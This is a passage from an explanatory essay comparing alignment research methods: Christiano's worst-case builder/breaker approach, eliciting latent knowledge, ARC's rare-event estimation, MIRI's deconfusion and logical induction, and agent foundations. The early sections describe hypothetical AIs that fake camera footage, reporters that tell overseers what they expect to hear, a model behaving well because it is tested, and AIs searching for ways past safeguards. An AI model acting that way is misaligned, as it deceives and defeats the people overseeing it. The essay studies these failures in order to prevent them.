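In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano turns the cryptographers' attitude into a research procedure. He wants to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most proposals for avoiding this depend on what networks happen to learn and how that changes as they grow. Christiano wants a training algorithm that works whatever those facts turn out to be.

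He proposes an algorithm and then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces egregious misalignment. If he finds one, he adds detail to check that the story holds together, and then changes the algorithm or drops it. If he can't find one, he makes the algorithm more specific, which usually makes a failure easier to find. An algorithm also fails if it costs so much more than ordinary training that developers who used it would fall behind their competitors.

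His simplest example is training on human feedback. An AI predicts what a set of cameras will show after each plan it could follow, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses plans that it expects people to rate highly. In Christiano's failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. Under some plans, it would gain influence in ways that no rater would notice and use that influence to feed the cameras fake footage. The fake footage can look better than any real future, so the AI picks one of those plans. It can do this without wishing anyone harm, because searching for the best-looking video includes searching for ways to fool the people watching.

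Christiano thinks something like this is pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain. He only needs it to be plausible, so he moves on to a better algorithm.

In iterated amplification, AI assistants help people evaluate plans by breaking hard questions into pieces small enough to check. This could fail if gradient descent found the AI's model of the world, including its physics, by searching through a huge number of candidates, because nobody can divide that search into pieces for an assistant. The model also predicts events off camera, such as what a distant computer is doing, but people have no way to access those predictions. Developers who refuse to use a model they can't check lose to competitors, but if they use it, the AI may again find a plan that hacks the cameras.

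The next proposal, imitative generalization, searches for a model of the world that people can understand and use to predict the videos. In Christiano's first story of how this fails, an AI simulates the world atom by atom and reads the video data off the simulated atoms. An explanation of how atoms relate to people or diamonds would make the model longer without improving its predictions, so the search would leave it out.

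This story turned out to be inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. But a more modest version, in which the AI reasons partly in terms unfamiliar to people, was consistent, so Christiano went back to improving the algorithm.

Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. Many readers found this far too optimistic because they thought any algorithm would fail under some conditions. He answers that worst-case alignment resembles a problem in theoretical computer science, where people surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't. He would also count a clear explanation of why alignment is impossible as a success. He concedes that his problem is much less precise than a normal one in that field, and says his estimate comes from "a soup of optimistic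 intuitions".

He answers the objection that safety needs experiments by saying that he wants both theory and experiments. He expects that even a very good algorithm on paper would need practical work that takes orders of magnitude more resources than the theory, and he thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight is coming. Starting on paper is faster because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out what it does in practice.

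The method depends on which stories count as "plausible". No algorithm will ever be acceptable if every logically possible story counts, but considering only likely stories would mean no longer planning for the worst case. Christiano treats a story as plausible until it contradicts something he knows about the world, and doesn't think he needs an exact boundary. He points out that early cryptographers also told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret before they had formal definitions of security. The comparison is fair, but cryptographers did get their formal definitions, and a story about the whole world can never be as exact as a description of a code.

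An exchange in the comments shows how easily people confuse what is possible with what is likely. Christiano had originally called egregious misalignment an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". Yudkowsky complained that newcomers would take this to mean that it was rare, when both men thought it was the default result of optimizing hard for almost anything. Christiano changed the wording. A third person pointed out that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet anyone could make money betting that real bridges will stay up. The reply was that this bet relies on somebody knowing how to design a bridge that stands. For alignment, the critical question is how far developers, like bridge builders, know how to make a design that works, and counting possible designs can't answer it.

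### Eliciting latent knowledge

In all three of Christiano's examples, the AI has information about a plan that its overseers can't get. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made this the central problem of ARC's research. They imagine a SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. An AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

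Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI must in some sense take the tampering into account. So Christiano and colleagues want to train an extra part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the information the predictor has.

The obvious approach, training the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, may not produce honest answers in harder cases, because two very different reporters would do equally well in training. One, a direct translator, puts the predictor's information into human terms. The other, a human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that instead.

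| What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe, and people can tell | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A thief took it, and people can tell | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief took it and hacked the camera in a way people would miss | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

The training data can include only the first two rows, because people would label the third wrongly. Both reporters therefore have the same loss. If people mislabel some examples, the human simulator even has the lower loss, because it copies their mistakes.

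Christiano and colleagues develop the problem as a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker describes a case where that training could produce the wrong one. To keep the cases simple, they assume that both the AI and the humans reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how facts depend on one another, used to infer hidden facts from observed ones. They don't claim that real networks work this way, but they require a training strategy to work even if a predictor happens to, "regardless of how likely that is".

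The builder next proposes having one person operate the vault and try to fool the others. If the operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws, an observer may never think of that one. The operator, who knows which flaw was used, then labels the data, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets some answers wrong. But the breaker can describe a reporter that imitates a more careful observer, one who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter passes training but fails later, when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

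So the builder has AI assistants teach people new science until they understand what the predictor has learned. The breaker answers that gradient descent may find useful knowledge far more efficiently than science does, so bringing people up to date would take too many resources. The builder then proposes to search directly for the best Bayes net that people could adopt. But that net might not contain anything that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, and people wouldn't know how to use it to answer the question.

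Christiano and colleagues also considered ways to make training favor the direct translator, such as penalizing reporters that need a lot of computation. These handled the simplest counterexamples but not all of them. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the problem is solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for proposals. It received 197 and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The competition drew people to the problem but did not solve it.

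McGrath, who prefers experiments, cited this research as a good example of when to reason from principles. He thinks it is worth doing if dangerous systems are close and researchers know the problems but have no idea how to solve them. The work was still hard to connect with real networks. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor found that the problem made sense philosophically but had trouble thinking of experiments to run on current models.

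### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

ARC now works on a problem that is easier to measure. In 2025 it reorganized its research around the single goal of predicting a network's behavior better than anyone could by running the network on random inputs. According to his website, Christiano is again ARC's executive director, a job Hilton held in between.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains why this would help with safety. Suppose developers have a detector that marks each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. They want to know how often the model produces a catastrophic output, and to train it until it almost never does. Testing the model on random inputs works badly if catastrophes are rare, because a million tests will usually miss something that happens once in a billion.

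Knowing how the system works could solve this. Suppose the detector responds only when three conditions hold together, each has a probability of one in a million, and the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

0.000001 × 0.000001 × 0.000001 = 10⁻¹⁸

Developers would need around 10¹⁸ samples to find this by testing the whole system. If they know the structure, they can estimate each condition separately, with about 3 million samples in total.

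ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that something like this is always possible. For any network there should be a short explanation of its structure, possibly one that no human could follow, and an algorithm that uses the explanation to estimate the network's average output. Given as much computing time as N test runs, the algorithm should do at least as well as the average of N random samples:

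squared error ≤ variance of the output / N

As stated, this would be trivial, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore requires the algorithm to answer a range of randomly chosen questions about the network, with an average error no greater than that of sampling.

The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which ARC can't yet define formally. Roughly, it must never assume that behavior it hasn't seen resembles behavior it has. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, and the network then gives 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic algorithm uses the observed outputs for those hundred inputs and keeps its estimate of 0 for all the others, unless it has an explanation of why the network would always give 1. This makes more sense for a model that may behave well because it is being tested than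 for an ordinary program, where it seems perverse.

ARC's main result so far is for multilayer perceptrons (simple networks made of successive layers) with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that starts from the known distribution of inputs and works through the network layer by layer. At each layer, it calculates approximate statistics for the numbers inside the network, such as their averages, how much they vary and how they vary together. It does this without running any inputs through the network. Tracking more of these statistics makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

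For a network with n units in each layer, they proved that the method reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling, apart from constant factors. The proof covers networks of fixed depth whose units apply polynomial functions. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and a more common type of unit, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of over 100. Its advantage grew as the event became rarer, which is the property that matters most for catastrophes.

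These networks haven't learned anything, however. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes how the researchers moved to simpler models after studying how to estimate rare outputs in more complicated ones. They hope to develop a method for networks with random weights, then adapt it at each step of training. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, which launched a 2026 contest, acknowledges that even the work on random weights is incomplete, because the methods break down as networks get deeper.

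*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the full plan. Software would monitor a model during training and record each piece of structure as it formed. An estimator would use these records to calculate the probability of catastrophe, and developers would train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

The plan involves watching training because of a worst case from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless, but an observer who had seen the structure form might still understand it.

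Much of this is missing. ARC does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of learned structure, and the account says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time recently deciding what behavior to train for. It has mostly paused its attempt to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, which is the work closest to the original SmartVault problem.

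In the SmartVault game, one plausible failure was enough to reject a proposal, however improbable that failure was. ARC would now accept a model whose estimated probability of catastrophe is low enough. The only part of the worst-case attitude that remains is ARC's refusal to trust a model's good behavior on a sample of inputs.

### Whether partial protection counts

Rejecting every plan that could fail also rules out measures that would make people safer. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% reliability prevents nine out of ten failures. Security professionals routinely accept some remaining risk. RSA, an encryption method that has protected a great deal of internet traffic, depends on factoring large numbers being difficult, which nobody has proved. In practice, defenders try to make an attack cost more than it is worth.

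Reasoning about limits can also be lopsided if it considers only the attacker's capabilities. An infinitely capable attacker will get past any fixed defense, but defenders can use AI too, so the outcome depends on the gap in capability between the two sides. Several AI systems might keep one another in check if they don't collude.

The earlier numbers support part of this objection. Suppose one plan in a million is catastrophic and three separate safeguards each catch 90% of those plans. If the safeguards fail independently, only one plan in a billion is both catastrophic and undetected, and a search over ten million plans has about a 1% chance of finding one. Without the safeguards, the same search would almost certainly find a catastrophic plan. With them, an AI would have to search a thousand times as many plans to have the same chance.

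But the safeguards won't fail independently if an AI is looking for a way past them. If all three rely on people watching a video, one convincing fake defeats them all. The AI may also get better at searching faster than people can add safeguards. Christiano and colleagues worry that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, before anyone can develop another.

Shlegeris's distinction helps show where each side is right. Every reduction in risk counts in full when nothing is searching for weaknesses, as in training. If a capable system is searching for them, partial measures give people more time, and their value depends on how much time people need and how they use it.

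Christiano and colleagues also argue that worst-case research is useful to people who settle for less than a guarantee. Experimenters can decide what to measure if they know how a method could break, and proposals that fail in the worst case are still candidates for practical use. Like others, they worry that theoretical work on alignment gets too little feedback, but they think their game provides some, because a builder or breaker who can't make an idea precise when challenged loses the round.

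The other main objection is that the method ignores helpful features of real networks. The Alignment Research Center says that its approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". For example, perhaps networks trained on human language tend to organize information in ways that make honest reporting easy to learn. The builder in the SmartVault game could not rely on that tendency, because the breaker could always describe a network without it.

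Christiano replies that he hasn't seen any alignment proposal whose success depends on real networks being complicated. A larger, messier network is more likely to have some part with a given good property, such as being easy to understand, but less likely to have that property in every part. A method that fails on simple reasoning will therefore probably fail on complicated reasoning too.

This is a good answer to the hope that messiness alone will help, but it is weaker against the suggestion that training consistently favors one kind of reporter. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first glance that a reporter trained on easy questions would turn out honest, and they admit that it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. Under their method, that uncertainty is enough to reject the strategy, whereas an experimenter would try to test which reporter training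 produces.

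## The case for clarifying concepts before building

A builder and a breaker can settle an argument only if they agree on what the proposal means. Christiano and colleagues wanted a reporter that tells people what the predictor knows, but there is no agreed definition of what it means for a neural network to know something. ARC has similar trouble defining "mechanistic". Researchers who practice deconfusion see unclear concepts like these as a main obstacle to safety, and they try to clarify them before anyone designs a safe system.

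### What deconfusion means

In MIRI's 2018 research update, Nate Soares defined deconfusion as, roughly, making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". MIRI was studying abstract problems about agents. Soares hoped the solutions would give future developers a clear view of the problem of building a safe AI, though he didn't expect the solutions to show anyone directly how to build one.

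His first example is infinity. As a ten-year-old, he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and wondered about subtracting infinity from both sides, which seems to show that 8 equals 0. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. In the 19th century, Georg Cantor resolved the puzzle by defining two collections as the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. Adding eight objects to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on doesn't change the collection's size, because the eight objects can pair with 1 to 8 and each old number n can pair with n + 8. Subtracting infinity fails because it has no single answer. Taking away the even numbers leaves infinitely many numbers, but taking away every number above 8 leaves eight.

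By age twenty, Soares no longer talked nonsense about infinity, because he had learned the concepts that Cantor and others worked out. He didn't need to be as good a mathematician as Cantor to learn them. This supports his case, since it means a few people can clarify concepts and everyone else can learn the result.

Another example comes from physics. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic effects, guided by intuitions that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed it in a few equations, which other physicists could then build on. This supports the claim that a field grows faster once someone states its ideas exactly. It gives less support to clarifying concepts before doing experiments, since Maxwell wrote his equations after Faraday had spent years in a laboratory.

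Soares believes that the discussion of AI risk has already been through one round of conceptual clarification. In 1998, he writes, conversations went in circles because people said that the economy was already superintelligent, or that anyone could just unplug a dangerous machine. Now, he says, a teenager can skip all that by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. But some of his examples are disagreements rather than confusions. "We could just unplug it" is a clear claim, and whether it is true depends on what the AI knows and can do. Better definitions can show people exactly what they disagree about without showing who is right.

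### Why vague words could be dangerous

Soares expects smarter-than-human AI to apply enormous "optimization" to real problems, and thinks people will have to deliberately aim it at particular tasks. The more powerful the AI, the more precise the aim needs to be. But he admits that he would struggle to explain what he means by "optimization" and "aiming" without talking nonsense, so he doubts that the concepts are ready for engineers to use. Developers could still build such an AI without these concepts, just as human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding it.

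For example, he can't yet properly state the question of how an AI that reasons about the real world differs from one that reasons only about a board. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo reason only about a board, so nobody needs to worry that they will take over the world, even on far more powerful computers. Some dangers arise only when an AI reasons about the real world. The argument about the off switch relied on this difference, because it assumed that the agent knew about its switch.

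The difference is hard to define. The AI doesn't need to consider the true laws of physics as a possibility, since ancient people reasoned well about the world without them. Perhaps it needs an internal model that represents all of reality in miniature, but Soares can't say why a hunter-gatherer's mistaken picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a model and a chessboard doesn't.

This gap is real, but engineers may not need to close it before they build. People built useful steam engines long before physicists worked out thermodynamics. They could learn from boiler explosions because no single one ended the industry. Soares's argument therefore depends on the claim that developers of superintelligence may get only one try.

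### The rocket analogy

Yudkowsky explains this kind of research in a fictional dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which MIRI published in 2018. In its world, engineers build good airplanes, but nobody has discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Alfonso expects that a pilot will one day point a "spaceplane" at the Moon and correct the course along the way. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, thinks a rocket pointed at the Moon won't get there, and that nobody knows how to plot a path that would.

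Beth's institute imagines a cannon on a perfectly round Earth with no air, and asks how fast it must fire a ball to make it circle the planet forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but she thinks anyone able to plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so she finds it alarming that her institute can't solve it.

The solution shows what such a problem can teach. A ball moving in a circle of radius R at speed v accelerates toward the center at v²/R. Near the ground, gravity makes things accelerate at g, or 9.8 meters per second squared. The ball stays at the same height if the two are equal:

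v²/R = g, so v = √(gR) = √(9.8 × 6,370,000) ≈ 7,900 meters per second

Nobody will ever build this cannon, but the calculation shows that an object in orbit is always falling and moving sideways fast enough to keep missing the ground. The same reasoning explains why the Moon stays up and why a spacecraft needs sideways speed as well as height.

Beth's colleagues also get stuck whenever they try to work out a rocket's position from its changing acceleration. They call this the problem of "logical undiscreteness", which readers will recognize as calculus. The name plays on "logical uncertainty", a problem MIRI had been working on.

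Alfonso suspects that Beth wants mathematics to reassure her. She replies that no theorem can guarantee where a real rocket will end up. But if engineers know that a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum, they might be able to add steering jets and get it there in practice. She is trying to raise the chance of success from roughly zero, not from 99% to 100%.

Exact statements also let researchers correct one another. If one researcher says what a simple design would do, another can show that it would do something else, and the first can change the design. But someone whose design is an enormous flowchart can always answer that it won't fail in the way a critic describes.

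The dialogue explains well why useful research might look irrelevant to engineers, but it is much weaker as evidence that MIRI's research is useful. The reader already knows that Beth is right about the Moon, whereas people dispute whether current AI methods are like pointing a rocket's nose at it. Even Newton's laws were only part of what the Moon landing needed, and *An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that engineers also had "a whole host of other problems" to solve.

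### How researchers go about it

Abram Demski, who has worked on many of these problems, describes how to clarify concepts in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022). He applies the game that Christiano and colleagues played to whole plans for safe AI. The players eventually notice that the same few words, such as "optimization", "agent", "values" and "beliefs", are too imprecise. They try to define one of these words more exactly, put the definition into the plan, and look for counterexamples again.

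Demski thinks a fussy technical objection is a good sign, because a breaker who saw a larger flaw should have raised it first. He also relaxes one rule by letting the builder argue that a failure is unlikely, provided the builder states the assumptions behind that claim.

One of his examples of a good result is the quantilizer, a formal stand-in for an AI that doesn't optimize too hard. The vague idea is that an AI looking for a fairly good plan is safer than one looking for the best possible plan. To make this exact, take the range of plans that people might ordinarily come up with, rank them by how well the AI expects them to do, and pick one at random from the top fraction q. This makes any given plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was before:

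P(catastrophe) ≤ P(catastrophe with an ordinary plan) / q

The definition of a quantilizer makes it possible to put a number on "too much optimization." If one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a catastrophic plan, even if all the catastrophic plans rank near the top. An AI that searched ten million plans for the highest-ranked one might be almost certain to choose a catastrophic plan.

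Researchers can then look for cases where the stand-in fails. A quantilizer that makes a thousand independent choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, has nearly a 10% chance of causing at least one. Ordinary plans may also be dangerous more often when people have never attempted the task. Both problems are much easier to find in the formula than in the vague idea.

A critic commenting on Demski's post thinks the game misleads players because they keep treating speculative dangers as real, until they are exploring only "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". In the critic's example, an AI is trained by rewarding it for approaching a diamond. A breaker might say the AI could come to care about the reward process instead of diamonds, and the players would then discard the method. The critic would rather find out which training conditions lead to which result, and believes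 experiments on current systems could narrow the uncertainty a lot. Demski answers that the builder is free to make that argument in the game. If players give counterexamples too much weight, he suspects the fault is in how they play.

A definition can also be exact and still be the wrong one. Adam Shimi, who came to alignment from theoretical computer science, warns about this in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021). Shimi thinks deconfusion should always serve some application, even if only to satisfy someone's curiosity, so the aim is to find a version of the concept that works for that application. But researchers with a mathematical background can be so relieved to have a formula that they study it and forget the concept. Shimi admits doing this with "goal-directedness".

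For example, someone might define an agent as anything that keeps some quantity near a fixed value. One can prove theorems about agents in this sense, but the theorems must also hold for a thermostat, so they may reveal little about a system that makes plans. A comment on Shimi's post recommends trying to define a concept for at least three uses, as unlike one another as possible, and then combining the results.

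Shimi also warns against judging definitions by the standards of pure mathematics, which values elegance and generality. Most good definitions in AI safety need only basic tools, such as graphs and probability distributions, and accuracy matters more than elegance. However, Shimi warns people trained in philosophy or the social sciences that they may use too little mathematics.

### Logical induction

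One of MIRI's main results shows the whole process of turning a vague question into a definition and a proof. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues asked how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

Mathematicians judge informally how likely unproven claims are to be true. For example, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within a fixed distance of each other. Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted by this proof to put more confidence in the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, but they had no rule for how much more. An AI would have to make such judgments too, because no system has time to work out everything that follows from its information.

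Standard probability theory can't explain what it means to give a probability to a mathematical statement that nobody has worked out. If a computer's output depends on a coin toss that nobody saw, each result has a probability of one half. One half also seems reasonable if the output depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and nobody has worked that out. But the answer follows from mathematics, so the theory requires a probability of zero or one.

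Garrabrant and colleagues show why. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. In standard logic, any statement implies a true one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. According to the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A:

P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(φ)

The left side is 1, so φ must also have probability 1. If φ is false, the same argument applied to "not φ" gives φ probability 0. A perfect reasoner in this sense is therefore never uncertain about mathematics.

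The problem was familiar by 1950, when the statistician I. J. Good discussed it. Later researchers listed properties that sensible probabilities should have, but it wasn't clear what would count as a solution.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. For every mathematical statement there is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.3 is a price of 30 cents. The reasoner posts new prices every day, while a slow theorem-proving program adds to a list of known theorems. Traders are programs that read the prices and place orders to buy or sell. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. To work out what is possible, the researchers consider every way of calling statements true or false that is logically consistent with the theorems proved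 so far. The logical induction criterion is then:

No efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

A trader is "efficiently computable" if the time it needs to produce its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Any sequence of prices that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor.

The digits of π show what this requires. Suppose that on day n, traders bet on whether digit number 10ⁿ is a 7. These digits soon become too distant for any efficient trader to compute in time. Suppose also that one in ten of them is a 7, in an order that no efficient program can predict. Nobody has proved this, but the known digits of π look that way. If the price stayed at 30 cents, a trader could sell one share each time:

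average profit per share = $0.30 − 0.10 × $1 = $0.20

After a thousand sales the trader would be about $200 ahead, and its profits would keep growing. To limit its losses, it could start with a fixed budget, never risk more than it had, and wait for the theorem prover to settle old bets before making new ones. If the price stayed at 5 cents, another trader could profit in the same way by buying. These opportunities disappear only if the price settles at 10 cents, so a logical inductor must come to assign these claims a probability of about 10%.

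Prices for related claims must also fit together. For example, a program can't output both 0 and 1 on the same run. If the market priced a claim that it outputs 0 at 70 cents and a claim that it outputs 1 at 60 cents, a trader could sell a share in each, collect $1.30 and pay out at most $1. A market that kept making such mistakes would lose money without limit, so its prices must come to add up properly, often long before anyone has time to run the programs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that if the prices fail to reflect a pattern that an efficient method can find, a clever trader can use the pattern to exploit the market.

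The criterion would be useless if no program could meet it, so Garrabrant and colleagues also constructed a program that does. For any single trader, they can find prices at which it makes no trades. They combine many traders into one, adding more each day, and set prices at which the combined trader makes no trades.

This works only if each trader's orders change smoothly as prices change. Consider the sentence "The price of this sentence is below 50 cents." At 40 cents the sentence is true, so traders should buy, and at 60 cents it is false, so they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would be buying or selling at every price. If its orders change smoothly from buying to selling, they pass through zero, so there is a price at which it does neither.

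Before this work, no theory explained why 10% is a better probability than 50% for a digit having a given value when mathematics already determines the digit, because the standard theory allowed only 0 and 1. Now 50% is worse in an exact sense, because a simple program could make unlimited money by betting against anyone who kept giving that answer.

There is also some evidence that the definition is a good one. Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 requirements for a reasoning method and designed the definition to meet just two of them, that a computer can carry out the method and that efficient traders can't exploit it. They then proved that ten others follow, including good calibration, which roughly means that claims the reasoner gives a 30% probability turn out true about 30% of the time. No method can meet all 17. For example, a computable reasoner whose beliefs become consistent in the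 limit can't also become certain of every general claim as it sees all of that claim's instances.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, it doesn't choose which questions are worth thinking about, and most of its guarantees apply only in the long run. They give no useful estimate of how long the price of the claims about π would take to approach 10 cents.

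Soares agrees that logical induction is of no use to people who build AI, and says it isn't meant to be. It excited him because, a few years earlier, nobody could write down any theory of sensible probabilities for mathematical facts, even in principle. Logical induction is progress on a confusing question, but whether it makes AI any safer depends on what researchers can build on it.

### The confusions that remain

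Demski and Scott Garrabrant grouped many of the remaining problems under the name embedded agency. Soares describes the subject as reasoning systems that have no sharp boundary with their environment, are smaller than it, must reason about themselves, and may have parts that work against each other. The delivery robot that chose between a shortcut and the main road had none of these difficulties, because it began with a list of routes and probabilities, as if it were separate from its environment.

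Each of these features causes trouble for the expected utility formula, which compares what would happen after each possible action. If the robot is a deterministic program, its code and inputs already determine which action it will take, so the claim that it takes a different one is a contradiction. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the parcel arrives early and that it never arrives. The robot therefore needs another way to work out what would happen if it did something else.

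An agent smaller than its world can't contain a complete model of that world, so it may not be able to list all the outcomes. An agent that plans ahead has to rely on conclusions it hasn't reached yet. Logical induction helps a little, because a logical inductor learns to trust its future probabilities more than its present ones. And an agent whose parts have different goals may have no single utility function to put into the formula.

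### Altair's defense and the reply

People who work on such problems call their field agent foundations, and others often ask them what experiments they plan to run. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair explains why the question feels out of place. Scientists look for theories that explain observations, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that don't have to describe anything real. Altair uses mathematics to study agents, which are real, but is still working out which mathematical objects describe them.

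Altair can't experiment on powerful agents, because they don't exist yet and would be deadly by default if they did. Altair thinks experiments on existing models wouldn't help either, because those models don't show the phenomenon in question. Altair doesn't feel short of data, because people have spent their whole lives around agents. Altair thinks what they know already contains the answers, much as axioms already contain the truth of a conjecture.

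One argument for clarifying concepts first is a comparison with the theory of computation. In 1936, Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules, and proved that no such machine can solve certain problems. For example, no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong. This holds for computers made of gears, transistors or anything else, and Turing proved it without experiments.

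Altair thinks agency may be similar. People need experience to find the right concept, but after that they may be able to make progress by proof. Altair doubts that Archimedes could have worked out the theory of computation, but believes that people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the 19th century, could have done it if they had thought it necessary.

Altair had written that Turing wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers. Commenters replied that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, and Altair conceded that they might be right. A more important difference between computation and agency is that Turing's definition soon had independent support of a kind that no definition of agency has. The logician Alonzo Church had started from a very different definition, and the two definitions proved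 to cover exactly the same computable functions.

The most detailed criticism is a comment on the post by someone outside AI safety. The critic argues that people remember the abstract mathematics that later proved useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't, so an elegant theory is still unlikely to describe anything real. Computation may be a misleading example for the same reason. The critic suggests, drawing on remarks by the AI researcher Conor Leahy, that it is one of the few intuitive ideas people have managed to formalize neatly.

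The critic also thinks there is plenty to test. Humans are intelligent and at least sometimes act like agents, and researchers can run cheap experiments on current AI models as often as they like. If a theory of agents makes no predictions about either, the critic asks, why expect it to apply to the first powerful AI? The critic adds that how closely a given system resembles an agent is a factual question. This last point seems to refute the claim that no more data is necessary, because no theorem about agents can establish that a given trained network is an agent.

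Another commenter defends thinking without experiments. Einstein's ideas about simultaneity came from thought experiments, and so did several of Galileo's basic concepts. Erwin Schrödinger predicted that the material of heredity would be an "aperiodic crystal" before anyone knew the structure of DNA. The commenter adds that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a method that rarely succeeds can still be worthwhile if its successes are valuable enough. The critic answers that scientists then checked such ideas against observations and threw out the ones that failed. The examples show that people can find important concepts by thinking, but not that they can tell by thinking alone which concepts are right.

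In reply, Altair accepts much of this. Altair worries constantly about whether assumptions match reality, and intends to look for concrete applications as soon as there is a theory with strong claims. No such theory exists after more than three years, and Altair would not be surprised if it took a few more. The eventual theory should yield testable predictions about current and near-future systems, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that existing models don't show the phenomenon. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so a theory of agency should at least explain what those systems lack.

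Both sides want a theory that people can test, but they disagree about how long researchers should be willing to work without one.

One commenter gives an example of the kind of test critics ask for. An ideal predictor would consider every program that could have produced the data so far and give more weight to shorter ones. The commenter expected language models to approximate this ideal reasonably well without special training, and reports that they apparently do, while calling the evidence very loose. The example shows that abstract theory can suggest experiments on real models, but it concerns learning, and a good predictor doesn't need to have goals.

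### At what level agency could have a definition

A 2026 series of LessWrong posts by Fernand0, *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, asks how abstract a definition of agency could be. Computation again serves as the model, because people can ask about it at several levels:

| Level | Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Any possible computer | What can a machine compute at all? | Mathematics |
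| Complexity | How fast do the time and memory needed grow as the problem gets bigger? | Mathematics |
| Practical computation | Which rates of growth are manageable? | General facts about our universe |
| Actual machines | What can this chip or this brain compute? | Physical details |

Fernand0 suggests finding the level of a proposed theory or safety method by asking how different a universe could be before the proposal stopped working. Some methods might work under any laws of physics, while others might depend on how particular machines operate.

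The question could also lead to a good argument for giving up on agent foundations. People who lose faith in it now stop working on it without having shown that the task is impossible. If someone could list every level and show that no definition at any of them has enough content to be useful for safety, that would be a proper refutation. Fernand0 would welcome either a refutation or a new direction that came out of the attempt.

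Logical induction belongs near the top of the table. Its theorems would hold under any laws of physics, and partly for that reason they are little help in estimating how long a real machine would take. Soares's question about aiming an AI at a chosen task belongs nearer the bottom, because what a trained network pursues depends on its data, structure and training process. If agency can be usefully defined only at that level, researchers will have to study trained systems to find the definition.

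## The case for starting from experiments, and the reply that they may not carry over

Empiricists would start by studying trained systems even if agency turned out to have a more abstract definition. They doubt that anyone can work out how advanced AI will behave without regularly correcting their ideas against observations, and they think current models can provide many of the observations needed.

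### Why fields need correction

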